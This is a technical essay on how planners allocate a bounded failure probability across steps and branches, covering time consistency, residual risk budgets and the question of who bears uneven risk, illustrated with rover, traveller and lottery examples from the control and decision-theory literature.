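Engineers have also moved risk on purpose and gained from it. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) treats the tolerated probability of failure as a resource that a planner divides up. The system moves under random disturbances and must stay within several limits at each step, such as the walls on either side of a track. By Boole's inequality, the plan meets the overall bound if the chance of breaking each limit stays within that limit's share of the risk and the shares add up to no more than the total. Each share sets a safety margin, which is how far the planned position must stay from the wall, and a smaller share requires a wider margin. Once the planner has fixed the shares, it faces an ordinary optimisation problem with no randomness.

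The simple choice is to give every limit the same share of the allowed risk. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2013), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, note that this wastes a good part of it. The 2008 algorithm starts with equal shares, solves for the best plan, and finds which margins limit the plan. Where the plan stays well clear of a wall, the algorithm reduces that wall's share towards the actual chance of hitting it. It then divides the released risk among the walls that hold the plan back, which narrows their margins, and solves again. The plan's cost never rises from one round to the next.

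Ono and Williams tested this on 237 random problems with ten steps, two limits per step and a 5% bound on total failure probability. Control effort averaged 0.0906 with their method and 0.3502 with an older method that replaced the joint constraint with a much stricter one. The older method's plans failed with a probability below one in 100,000, far under the 5% allowed, while the new plans failed 3.78% of the time. A sampling method needed nearly as little control effort, 0.0959, but took 212 seconds per problem, compared with a third of a second for theirs.

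*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses Boole's inequality to split a joint constraint and chooses the shares of risk while the controller is running. *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) keeps the equal split, which it describes as the standard approximation, but notes that the shares could be optimised together with the controller. In a small planning problem, *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) compared giving more risk to late steps, giving more to early steps, and splitting it equally. Giving more to early steps produced the lowest violation probability, 0.25% over 4,000 simulated noise samples, but also permitted the smallest control input, 0.2373 on average. The equal split was in between on both measures.

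This transfer is milder than the one in the rover example. The 2008 planner fixes a single sequence of controls for all runs, so risk moves only among the steps and walls of one plan. The plan never sends some runs onto a more dangerous course in response to an observed event.

Operators can restrict transfers of risk by dividing the bound into separate limits. Ono, Williams and Blackmore plan the flight of a small personal aircraft from Provincetown to Bedford. Their user limits the probability of failing to reach the scenic area or the destination on time to 1%, and the probability of entering a storm or a no-fly zone to 0.0001%. The planner can shift risk between steps of the flight, but it can't exceed the 0.0001% limit to improve its chance of arriving on time. In the rover example, dividing the bound by type of failure would change nothing, because both routes risk the same type of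 failure.

### Averages that conceal a bad branch

The same arithmetic applies to any limit on an expected cost. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) observe that low costs early in a run can offset high costs later, and that low-cost runs can offset high-cost ones.

In language model training, the branches are prompts. *Safe RLHF* (2023) aims to make a model as helpful as possible while keeping its responses harmless. Guaranteeing that every possible response is safe proved too demanding, so the method instead limits the expected cost over all prompts and responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the resulting problem "safety compensation", where very safe responses to some prompts make up for unsafe responses to others. This is easier with the method's cost scores than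 with failure probabilities, because any score of zero or less counts as safe and scores can go well below zero. One response with a score of −3 cancels three harmful ones with a score of +1 each. A rover's risk in clear weather can't drop below zero, which limits how much storm risk the clear weather can offset.

*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example of a planner that accepts a branch whose expected cost exceeds the limit. A rover can drive through a cave tunnel that has rocks with probability 0.5. Rocks damage the wheels, at a cost of 10, and the expected total cost must not exceed 5. The rover can go round the tunnel, for a cost of 5 and a reward of 10. Or it can approach the tunnel, where a sensor that is right 80% of the time reports whether there are rocks, and then drive through for a reward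 of 12. If the sensor reports rocks, there is an 80% chance that the tunnel has them, so the expected cost of driving through is 8. If it reports no rocks, the expected cost is 2. The two reports are equally likely, so driving through whatever the sensor reports has an expected cost of exactly 5. This policy meets the limit, earns 12 instead of 10, and is optimal.

In half of all runs, the rover receives a warning of rocks and drives in anyway, at an expected cost well above the limit, even though another available action would keep it within the limit. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". They attribute it to how the problem is posed, so a better algorithm for the same problem would not prevent it.

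Restricting the search to deterministic policies does not remove the uneven risk. The problem is easy to see in randomised policies, since an optimal one may toss a coin between a plan that exceeds the limit and earns more and a plan that respects it and earns less. But the cave policy also has uneven risk, even though it takes the same action after every report and the only chance involved is in the terrain and the sensor. The rover's policy is deterministic too, since it takes the fast route in every storm, and its risk is still uneven.

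In the cave example, the cost limit of 5 doesn't change the optimal plan. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, too high to restrict anything, the optimal policy still earned 12 at a cost of 5. The right charge on cost is therefore zero. In the rover example, the bound does change the plan, because it rules out the fast route in clear weather.

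## What happens when the plan is solved again during the run

The rover's best fixed policy takes the careful route in clear weather and the fast route in a storm. Suppose a storm comes and the operators run the planner again with the same rewards, risks and 5% limit, but with the storm certain. The fast route's 40% risk now exceeds the limit, so the planner returns the careful route, which contradicts its first answer.

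In *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems*, Osogami and Morimura (2012) call a problem time-consistent if a policy that is optimal from one state is also optimal from every state it can lead to at the next step. They regard consistency as a minimal requirement for any problem that people solve repeatedly, and they support this with an example in which repeated solving guarantees a loss.

### A traveller who solves the problem twice

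A traveller wants to get from A to C through one of two junctions, B or B′. Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy with probability 0.2, and the traveller finds out which on reaching the junction. Osogami and Morimura (2015) list the travel times in minutes in *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state*.

| Road | Normal traffic | Busy traffic |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, or A to B′ | 10 | 10 |
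| B′ to B | 5 | 5 |
| B to C | 50 | 110 |
| B′ to C | 60 | 70 with probability 0.8, 150 with probability 0.2 |

The traveller minimises the expected travel time under a limit on the risk of a long delay. In the 2012 paper, the entropic risk measure of the travel time X, (1/γ) ln E[exp(γX)], must be at most 130 minutes, with the sensitivity γ set to 0.1 per minute. For a trip of known length, this measure equals that length, and a small chance of a very long trip raises it far above the average.

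| Plan at departure | Expected time | Entropic risk |
|---|---|---|
| A–B–C | 72.0 | 104.0 |
| A–B′–C | 75.2 | 127.8 |
| A–B′–B–C | 77.0 | 109.0 |
| A–B′, then through B if normal, straight to C if busy | 71.2 | 127.8 |

The last plan is the fastest on average and meets the limit, so the traveller drives to B′. If traffic turns out to be normal, solving again at the junction gives the same plan. If it is busy, the direct road now has an entropic risk of 143.9 minutes, which exceeds the limit. The only option left is the detour through B, which is certain to take 125 minutes in total.

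A traveller who always follows the latest solution therefore drives A–B′–B–C whatever the traffic. That takes 65 minutes in normal traffic and 125 in busy traffic. Driving A–B–C would have taken 60 and 120, so the traveller loses five minutes either way. The loss comes from starting on one plan and finishing on the other, although either would have been reasonable if followed to the end.

The example doesn't depend on the unusual risk measure. Suppose a trip of more than 150 minutes counts as a failure and the traveller limits the failure probability to 5%. The plan at departure fails with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% and is still the fastest on average. At B′ in busy traffic, the direct road fails with probability 20%, so the traveller must again take the detour. In their 2015 report, Osogami and Morimura get the same result from a limit of 360 on the variance of the travel time. With the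 travel times above, the plan's variance is about 359 at departure and 1,024 at the junction in busy traffic.

The rover can lose reward in the same way. Suppose it can take the fast route only if it leaves the base with a heavy spare battery, whose weight lowers the reward by 0.3 in either kind of weather. The original plan is still worthwhile, since it earns 9.7 on average, while taking the careful route in both kinds of weather without the battery earns 9.2. If the operators solve again in the storm and switch to the careful route, the rover has carried the battery without needing it, and the average falls to 8.9.

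Solving again sometimes gives a better plan. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example with a limit on variance. The first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. One policy then adds 10 in either case, so the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. Another adds 20 if the first stage cost 0 and 10 if it cost 10, so the total is always 20 and the variance is zero. If the limit is below 25, the planner has to choose the second of these two policies, which wastes 10 when the first stage costs 0. Once that has happened, neither policy has any variance left, so a planner that solved again would choose to add only 10. This breaks the original limit, though the change seems hard to object to.

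### Which limits avoid the contradiction

Osogami and Morimura prove that a problem is time-consistent if its objective and its constraint each meet a condition. If one plan is certain to rank at least as well as another at some later step, and may rank better, the objective must also rank it better in at least one state a step earlier. Expected value and the entropic risk measure satisfy this condition, but variance and the average over the worst 20% of outcomes do not. A traveller who minimises that average, with no limit, drives to B′ and then always takes the detour.

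The constraint must ensure that any policy that meets it now will also meet it in every state that can follow. A limit on the longest possible travel time has this property, because that time cannot rise as the traveller learns more. A limit on the entropic risk measure does not, since the measure rises from 127.8 to 143.9 minutes when the traffic turns out to be busy. The condition is also necessary in the sense that, if a constraint violates it, the problem is inconsistent for some objective.

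For any limit strictly between 0 and 1 on a run's total failure probability, a policy that meets the limit at the start can exceed it in a later branch. A fixed policy's failure probability stays the same on average as observations arrive, so if the policy uses the whole 5% and an observation lowers the risk in one branch, the risk in another branch must rise above 5%. A limit of zero avoids this, because a policy with no risk at the start has none in any branch that can occur. Some problems with a positive limit can also be time consistent. If the rover had only careful routes, its planner would return them before and after the storm.

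To fix this, Osogami and Morimura impose at departure every limit that the traveller might face later, which turns the constraint into a per-history limit. This rules out the plan through B′ from the start, so the traveller drives A–B–C. The expected time is 72.0 minutes, 0.8 minutes more than first calculated for the original plan, and solving again during the run gives the same plan.

### Haviv's example and the changed limit

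Under Bellman's principle of optimality, the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the plan has reached, which is why dynamic programming can work backward from the last step. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the only optimal policy for a constrained problem can violate this principle.

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce Haviv's example. From the starting state, the system moves with probability 0.5 into a group of states it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the decision-maker chooses between two actions. Action a yields $10 per step, while action b yields $20 per step but puts the system in bad states 10% of the time. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

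Choosing b would give an expected share of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, above the limit of 0.125, so the only allowed policy chooses a. If the problem is solved again at y, b is allowed because its share is only 0.1, and it earns twice as much as a. The original plan allows less risk at y than the new solution does because the other branch already uses 0.1 of the permitted 0.125. This is the opposite of the rover's case, where the original plan allows more risk in the storm than a new solution would.

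Chong and colleagues answer that the original plan does stay optimal at y, but for a problem with a different limit. If the system reaches y with probability p and the expected share in the other branches is q, the limit at y becomes

(original limit − (1 − p) × q) / p.

In Haviv's example, the changed limit is (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05. Action b breaks this limit, so a is the right choice at y. For the rover, the same formula gives a residual budget of 41% in the storm, and the fast route stays within it.

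The result follows from an exchange argument. Suppose some continuation from the storm had a risk of at most 41% and a higher expected reward than the fast route. The operators could have used it in the original plan instead of the fast route. The total risk would still have been within the 5% limit and the expected reward would have been higher, so the original plan would not have been optimal.

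Chong and colleagues prove their theorem with a Lagrange multiplier, which for the rover is the penalty λ for each failure. They show that the multiplier that solves the problem from the start also satisfies Bellman's equation at every state the policy can reach. The operators could therefore keep the penalty instead of the limit when they solve the plan again. With λ = 12, the fast route in the storm scores 10 − 0.40 × 12 = 5.2 and the careful route 1.88, so the new solution still takes the fast route. In clear weather the fast route scores 9.78 and the careful route 9.88, so it still takes the careful one. The penalty alone isn't enough when two actions tie, as the routes in clear weather do at λ = 10, because a planner that chose the fast route every time would exceed the limit.

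Haviv's example has groups of states that the system can't leave. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) points out that problems of reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states always have this structure, because the model contains both a target set and an unsafe set. The paper recasts the problem as a zero-sum game and solves for the Lagrangian, the objective with the charge included, by repeated updates.

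The changed limit can also become so loose that it restricts nothing. Chong and colleagues illustrate this with a lottery. A player wins with a small probability ε. A winner chooses whether to squander the money or save it, and a loser chooses whether to buy a yacht. The expected share of time that the player spends broke must not exceed 0.3. A loser who buys the yacht is broke 40% of the time, so the plan forbids it, and a loser without a yacht is broke 20% of the time. The limit for a winner is then

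(0.3 − (1 − ε) × 0.2) / ε = 0.2 + 0.1/ε.

This share of time reaches its maximum of 1 at ε = 1/8. Chong and colleagues report that squandering is optimal for any ε below 1/11. The plan allows a winner to go broke because winning is so unlikely that it barely affects the average, and they stress that the winner's wealth has nothing to do with it. They blame the form of the constraint. Haviv would rather limit the share of bad states in every run, but whether to change a limit in this way depends on values as much as mathematics.

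### Keeping the plan, resetting the limit or carrying the budget

During a run, the operators can keep the original plan, solve again with the original limit (which resets the budget), or solve again with the residual budget. The table compares these options for the rover in the storm and for a separate case in which a rover has just survived a first leg with a 3% risk.

| Practice | Limit in the storm | Route in the storm | Expected reward over all weather | Limit after a 3% leg | Highest total risk with that leg |
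|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the plan | None beyond the plan | Fast | 10.0 | None beyond the plan | 5% |
| Reset to 5% | 5% | Careful | 9.2 | 5% | 7.85% |
| Carry the residual budget | 41% | Fast | 10.0 | 2.06% | 5% |

Resetting the limit is too strict after some events and too loose after others. The rover loses 8 units of reward to a reset in the storm, or 0.8 on average over all runs, but the run-level bound still holds. Observing the weather carries no risk, and if the risk is at most 5% in each kind of weather, the average is too. A reset after such an observation breaks the bound only if the limit can't be met after some outcome, as in Haviv's example. Suppose that 10% of rovers break down in the shadow, where even the best continuation fails 30% of the time. If the other 90% each get a new 5% limit, the total failure probability can reach 3% + 4.5% = 7.5%.

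Resetting the limit after the rover has survived part of the run nearly always loosens the bound, because the rover has already used some of its risk budget. Each further reset increases the excess over the original limit. If the operators reset the limit to 5% before each of ten steps, and the planner uses all of it on the next step each time, the rover survives with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The total risk is about 40%, although every plan met its 5% limit.

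Keeping the original plan avoids both errors but rules out any improvement. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, explain that exact optimal policies are usually too hard to compute, so planners search a restricted family and get a policy that is not quite optimal. Solving again from the state the system has actually reached can then find a better one. For example, the rover's operators might discover another route through the storm with a reward of 11 and a risk of 30%. If they carry the 41% budget, they can switch to it.

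To carry the budget, the operators need to know what the plan would have done in the other branches. Wang and Gros propose a rule that doesn't require this. At each new calculation, the planner calculates the probability that the previous plan would stay safe from the present state to the end of the mission. The new plan's probability of staying safe must be at least γ times that value, where γ is at most 1. With γ = 1, a new plan made in the storm must have at least a 60% chance of staying safe, because the fast route has a 60% chance.

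The rule keeps the run-level bound because replacing the rest of a plan with one at least as safe in every state can't reduce the average safety. If the initial plan is safe with probability S₀ and the fractions are γ₁, γ₂, …, the whole run is safe with probability at least S₀ × γ₁ × γ₂ × …, and the designer chooses the fractions so that this product equals the required level. The new problem always has a solution, because the previous plan satisfies the condition.

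This rule is simpler, but it can be stricter than the residual budget. Suppose that the operators begin with the careful route in both kinds of weather, which is 99% safe. They need only 95%, so if they plan again just once, after observing the weather, they can set γ to 0.95/0.99. A new plan in the storm must then be at least 95% safe, which excludes the fast route, whereas the residual budget would allow a risk of 41%. The rule gives every branch the same proportional slack, although it would be best to use it all in the storm. The rule can also become stricter over time. If the operators switch to the storm route with a 30% risk, the next plan is compared with one that is 70% safe, and they can't go back to a 40% risk unless they use some of the slack in γ.

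### The budget as part of the state

A planner can also include the budget in the problem from the start, so that it plans every later limit together with the actions. Chow and Pavone do this by treating the pair of state s and budget b as a single, larger state. Their equation covers a whole family of risk measures. For a failure probability, it becomes

V(s, b) = the maximum of [ reward + Σ p(s′) V(s′, b(s′)) ],

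where the planner chooses both an action and a budget b(s′) for each safe next state s′, subject to

r + Σ p(s′) b(s′) ≤ b.

The immediate risk r, which is the probability that the action leads straight to failure, plus the weighted average of the later budgets must not exceed the present budget. If a budget is below the lowest achievable risk, the problem has no solution there, so the planner must avoid assigning such budgets.

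For the rover with fixed routes, the planner works backward from the end. In clear weather, a budget from 1% up to 6% allows the careful route, with a reward of 10, and a budget of 6% or more allows the fast route, with a reward of 10.5. In the storm, a budget from 1% up to 40% allows a reward of 2, and 40% or more allows a reward of 10. Before departure, the planner divides the 5% between the two kinds of weather. Giving 5% to each earns 9.2 on average. Giving 6% to clear weather would use 5.4% and break the limit. The planner chooses to give 1% to clear weather, which leaves 41% for the storm and earns 10.0 on average.

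When the storm comes, the new problem starts from the state "storm, with a budget of 41%", and its solution is the fast route. Chow and Pavone prove that the enlarged problem is time-consistent in this sense. They also give a rule that changes the budget by exactly as much as the optimal policy's execution risk changes. The rover's execution risk rises from 4.9% to 40% in the storm, so its budget rises from 5% to 40.1%. This matches the risk tolerance that Huynh and colleagues construct. The rule leaves 0.1 points of unused budget in each branch, whereas the split of 1% and 41% gives all the unused budget to the storm.

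However, the uneven risk remains, although Chow and Pavone's worked example seems at first to show otherwise. It uses the lottery with a winning probability of 0.1 and a limit of 0.3 on the probability of bankruptcy. After a win, squandering gives a satisfaction of 50 and certain bankruptcy, and saving gives 30 with a 5% risk. After a loss, squandering gives 20 with a 40% risk, and saving gives 10 with a 20% risk. They report that their equation selects saving in both cases, with an expected satisfaction of 12.

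This is not the optimum by the paper's own figures. Squandering after a win and saving after a loss has an expected value of 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, and its bankruptcy risk of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 is within the limit. The planner should therefore give a risk budget of 1 to the winner and 0.2 to the loser. A winner who solves the problem again with that budget squanders the money as planned and is certain to go bankrupt.

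In Huynh and colleagues' version, the bound may barely restrict a branch with a large budget. They let the tolerated risk vary continuously with the system's random disturbances, and the controller chooses both how to steer and how strongly the tolerance responds to each disturbance. In each state, the useful range of the tolerance runs from the lowest achievable failure probability to the failure probability of the policy that would be optimal without any bound. At the lower limit, the controller has no freedom left and must let the tolerance follow the lowest achievable risk. At or above the upper limit, the controller does best to ignore the bound. In the storm, the rover's range runs from 1% to 40% and its tolerance is 40.1%, so it behaves exactly as it would without the bound.

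Solving the enlarged problem takes much more computation. The budget is continuous, and if a planner divides it into 1,000 levels, its table of states becomes 1,000 times as large. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (Wang and Gros, 2022) explains why ordinary dynamic programming can't handle the bound directly. A planner can pass a penalty proportional to the failure probability, like the charge λ, backward one step at a time. A bound acts like a penalty that starts only above 5% of total risk, so the penalty on one branch depends on the risk in the others. The paper also shows that an exact method exists if the state includes an extra component, but this component is itself a function, which makes the calculation much harder.

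Other exact methods add different variables to the state. Schmid and colleagues (2026), who minimise the cost of successful runs only, track whether the run is still safe and how much cost it has accumulated, and they search for a suitable charge λ. In their test, a simulated delivery robot had to reach its target safely with a probability of at least 0.6. The standard method, which counts the cost of all runs, gave up on some deliveries and took a long, safe route in the others, and its successful runs cost 21.8 on average. Their method reduced this to 19.7 over 1,000 simulated runs.

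Uneven risk can arise in this formulation too. The method may give a run a weight of zero once its cost exceeds a threshold that depends on λ. After that, neither the run's cost nor its safety counts, so the objective gives no reason to keep the robot safe. Two robots in the same place can therefore face different risks because one accumulated more cost earlier.

### Planning windows and lost feasibility

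Many controllers solve their problem again at every step by design. In model predictive control, the controller plans over a window of the next few steps, applies the first action, measures the new state and plans again. Operators may believe that such a controller limits the failure probability of the whole run when it limits only that of each window. Wang and Gros (2022) note that researchers use "joint chance constraint" for a constraint on the whole mission, on several limits at a single step, and sometimes on the planning window alone.

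Suppose a rover has a mission of 50 steps and its controller limits the failure probability to 5% in each window of ten steps. If the risk is spread evenly, the rover survives each block of ten steps with probability 0.95 and the whole mission with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so the total risk is about 23%. The total would be higher if the controller always put most of the window's risk into the step it was about to take. Wang and Gros instead let the window shrink, so that it always ends when the mission does and the limit covers all the remaining steps.

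When the plan is solved again at every step, the next problem may also turn out to have no solution. Control engineers call the property that it will have one recursive feasibility, or resolvability. If the disturbances have a known maximum size, a designer can tighten the constraints so that any problem with a solution now also has one at the next step. With unbounded disturbances, such as normally distributed noise, the system can reach states from which no plan meets the limit. Ono (2012), in *Joint chance-constrained model predictive control with probabilistic resolvability*, therefore proposed a weaker guarantee. If the current problem has a solution, his algorithm has solutions at future steps with a certain probability, and it also guarantees a joint chance constraint over a finite horizon.

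When the planning problem has no solution from the measured state, controllers commonly plan from the state they predicted earlier, or from a mixture of the two. The guarantee made at the start of the run then remains formally valid. Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object that this ignores the facts. A low probability of a puncture, calculated before a journey, is no use to a driver who already has a flat tyre. They also find it contradictory that such methods reject a state as a starting point and then accept the same state later in the run.

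The controller of Fiacchini and colleagues always plans from the measured state and relaxes the constraints when it has to. For example, a vehicle may have to stay within five metres of the centre of a corridor with a given probability at each future step. If a gust has pushed it so far out that no control can achieve this, the planner widens the corridor by a factor, say 1.3, so that a solution exists. A penalty in the objective keeps the factor small. Fiacchini and colleagues prove that, on average, the need for relaxation disappears over time as the vehicle returns to its normal range.

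This objection applies only partly to a controller that carries a residual budget. It plans from the measured state, and only its limit depends on the original plan. As long as the model is right, it always has a feasible plan. If 10% of rovers break down in the shadow and then face an unavoidable 30% risk of failure, they add 3 percentage points to the total failure probability. Any plan that met the 5% bound already included those points, so the residual budget of a broken-down rover is at least 30%. A controller that resets the limit to 5% finds no solution for that rover.

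If an event occurs that the model left out, the residual budget is undefined, because the formula divides by the probability of that branch, which was zero in the original plan. The operators then have to choose a new limit. The smallest relaxation of the constraint would be to set it at the lowest risk the rover can still achieve.

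## Deciding whether unequal risk between branches is acceptable

Once the storm has arrived, the rover's operators can follow the original plan and take the fast route, with a 40% risk of losing the rover, or apply the 5% limit again from that point and take the careful route. Each choice respects the limit under one interpretation, so the operators have to decide what the limit was for.

### The case for keeping to the plan

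The operators asked for a total failure probability of at most 5%, and the plan's is 4.9%. If they had also wanted to limit the risk in a storm, they could have set that limit before departure. The point of limiting only the total is to let the plan take more risk where it earns the most reward. Refusing the fast route in the storm lowers the expected reward from 10.0 to 9.2 and the total failure probability to 1%, well below the 5% the operators said they would tolerate.

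Chong and colleagues give a similar defense of a limit that changes during the run. They argue that arriving at a state differs from starting there, because getting there has already used some of the slack in the constraint. They quote Denardo's textbook version of Bellman's principle and ask whether the remaining decisions must be optimal for the same problem. They call the changed limit "not an unreasonable predicament".

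A plan is also worth more if its makers can rely on it being followed. The heavy spare battery, for example, was worth carrying only if the operators kept to the fast route in the storm. People find it hard to bind themselves in this way, but an engineer can write the storm route into the rover's software and leave no means of changing it.

Economists have studied such self-binding since Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), which considers a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over time and gives less weight to later satisfactions. Unless the weight falls by the same proportion with each unit of delay, the plan that is best today will not be best tomorrow, even if everything turns out as expected. A consumer who doesn't notice this keeps abandoning plans, but one who does can use precommitment, which means removing his later options or attaching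 a penalty to them. Strotz did this by taking his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest he gave up. The other strategy is consistent planning, in which the consumer chooses the best plan among those he will follow.

All three kinds of behaviour are possible in the spare battery example. Operators who don't foresee their own change of mind load the battery, switch routes in the storm and earn 8.9. Operators who lock in the fast route earn 9.7. Operators who know they will refuse the fast route in the storm, and can't prevent it, do best to leave the battery behind and earn 9.2.

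The analogy with Strotz's consumer is loose. He leaves out risk, and his consumer's preferences shift as time passes. The rover's operators may want the same things they wanted at the start, and the conflict arises because they apply the same 5% to a smaller set of possible outcomes. But his explanation of why people don't precommit more often also applies to the rover. He thinks they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they are willing to give something up to keep their options open. A rover locked into the fast route couldn't use a better storm route that its operators discovered on the way. Carrying the residual budget forward lets them switch while keeping the total failure probability within the limit.

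### The case against

The opposing view is that a limit in the storm should depend only on what can still happen in the storm. In *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, Shapiro (2008) defines time consistency as the requirement that the optimality of a decision should not depend on scenarios that decision-makers, if they believe their model, know can no longer occur. He adds this to the standard requirement that a decision can't use information that has not yet arrived.

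The 41% residual budget fails Shapiro's test because it depends on the risk of the careful route in clear weather, which is 1%. If that risk were 2%, the clear branch would use 1.8 percentage points of the total, the limit in the storm would be 32%, and the operators would have to give up the fast route, even though the storm, the rover and the route would be the same. Under Shapiro's test, operators already in the storm have no reason to consider the clear-weather risk.

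Haviv raises the same kind of objection, and Chong and colleagues concede much of it. They suspect that their theorem about the changed limit would not satisfy him, since one could argue that a constraint should not depend on what happened in the past. They call this a "legitimate concern". They use their own lottery example, in which the winner may go broke because winning is so rare, to show how unreasonable the changed limit can become.

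Making the budget part of the state does not meet Shapiro's objection either. In one of his examples, a planner minimises a sum of risk measures, one for each stage, each based on the average cost of that stage's worst outcomes. The planner can solve this problem backward, one stage at a time, if it carries along a threshold for each stage. But it has to fix the thresholds at the start by considering every scenario, so later decisions still depend on scenarios that have become impossible. Shapiro therefore classes the problem as inconsistent. The 41% is also fixed at the start by considering every branch.

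Chow and Pavone nevertheless describe their problem with a budget in the state as time-consistent, because solving it again from the current state and budget gives the original plan. The two papers use different definitions of time consistency. Shapiro and Pichler (2016), in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*, call the idea that later decision-makers should not change a policy "rather vague", since it doesn't specify the criterion of optimality at each later stage. The operators in the storm could apply the residual budget or the original 5%, and requiring consistency alone doesn't determine which.

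Shapiro says that a policy can fail his criterion and still be put into practice, and that the criterion is one more consideration when choosing an objective.

### Whether past risks may count

Decision theorists have had a similar argument about people who do not maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the values of the outcomes. Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that, given a technical continuity condition, anyone who meets two requirements must maximise expected utility. According to the abstract of his paper, behaviour must be consistent in every part of a decision tree, and it must depend only on the consequences. The second requirement, consequentialism, means that someone deciding partway through a tree ignores the branches that did not occur.

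A planner with a run-level failure bound does not maximise expected utility. Its choice of route in the storm can change when only the clear-weather risk changes, as it does when that risk rises from 1% to 2%. The planner must therefore give up one of Hammond's requirements. If the operators reset the limit in the storm, they ignore the other branches but contradict their plan. If they carry the residual budget, they keep the plan but let a branch that did not occur affect their decision.

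*Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically* describes the second course as the more common reply to Hammond and attributes it to Machina and McClennen, among others. It reports that Karni and Safra instead adopt Strotz's consistent planning and let the plan at the start differ from the one people would prefer to keep. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argues that a risk someone has run without harm is gone in the sense that the person has already borne it, but that it may still be relevant to what the person should do next.

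Drawing lots shows why this is plausible. Two drivers have one dangerous trip to make, and they agree that a draw is fairer than simply picking one of them. The loser then asks for a second draw, arguing that a draw is still fairer than simply sending her. If only the future counts, it is hard to refuse her this draw or any later one. The natural reply is that she has already had an even chance of staying at home.

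Machina's argument supports only one part of the calculation behind the 41%, which is subtracting the clear-weather risk to bring the storm's limit down from 50%. The rover ran that risk even though a storm came instead, so subtracting it fits his idea of a risk already borne. But the limit is so high because the calculation divides by the storm's probability of 0.1. Someone who accepts that past risks count can still ask why a greater danger should be acceptable once a storm has come, just because the storm was unlikely.

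Maximising expected utility would not rule out the high risk. If the operators drop the bound and subtract 12 units of reward for each lost rover, they satisfy both of Hammond's requirements, and their choice of route in the storm does not depend on the risk in clear weather. They still choose the fast route, with its 40% risk. So even operators whose decisions are consistent in every sense discussed here have to decide whether 40% is too much.

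### Whether the risk is avoidable, and what avoiding it costs

In the storm, 39 of the 40 percentage points of risk are avoidable, but nobody can reduce the 30% risk that the rover faces after breaking down in the shadow. Objecting to that 30% after the breakdown makes little sense, and a rule that forbids it would leave the operators with no permitted action.

Chong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from Haviv's example. Haviv prefers to limit the share of bad states in every run, and he shows in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that this avoids the conflict with Bellman's principle. But no policy can meet this limit in his example, because half the runs enter a group of states where the share is too high under every policy. Chong and colleagues propose applying constraints only to the consequences of decisions. When the decision-maker chooses between two actions, she has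 no control over the half of the runs that enter that group, so those runs should not count toward the limit. The more profitable action is then permitted both at the start and later.

Under this proposal, the more profitable action pushes the average failure probability over all runs above the original limit. Someone who has promised a regulator or a customer a limit on the total failure probability can't leave out the uncontrollable part, because the promise covered it.

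An avoidable risk can be judged by what the operators gain from taking it. The fast route is worth taking in the storm if a rover costs less than about 20.5 units of reward, and in clear weather if it costs less than 10. These thresholds cover only the price of the rover, because the expected rewards already include the lost samples. If a replacement costs the equivalent of 15 units, the operators would choose the same plan even without the bound, so they have no reason to regret the uneven risk.

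If replacing the rover costs 30 units, the extra risk in the storm adds an expected loss of 0.39 × 30 = 11.7 units in exchange for 8 units of extra reward, so the fast route loses 3.7 units on average each time the rover takes it. The planner still selects that route because the bound permits it and the reward doesn't include the replacement cost. The operators should then change the objective or set a separate limit for the storm. When a failure would kill someone, they may be unwilling to assign a value to the loss, which makes a direct limit on the risk in each branch more attractive.

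### Who bears the risk

When a rover is empty, the same operators gain the extra samples and bear the losses in the storm, so moving risk between kinds of weather doesn't move it onto anyone else. A crew on board would be in a similar position before departure. Each member would face a total risk of 4.9%, compared with 5% under a plan that drove equally dangerously in all weathers.

Suppose instead that the clear-weather route passes a northern camp, the storm route passes a southern camp, and a failure injures people in the camp the rover is passing. The table compares the probability of an accident at each camp, calculated before anyone knows the weather.

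| Plan | Northern camp | Southern camp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful in clear weather, fast in a storm | 0.9% | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| Routes mixed so that the risk is 5% in each kind of weather | 4.5% | 0.5% | 5.0% |

The two plans have nearly the same total failure probability, but moving from the even plan to the uneven one multiplies the southern camp's risk by eight and cuts the northern camp's to a fifth. The even plan isn't obviously fair either, since it gives the northern camp nine times the southern camp's risk. Giving each branch equal risk is a different aim from giving each person equal risk, so a designer who cares about the people has to calculate the risk for each group.

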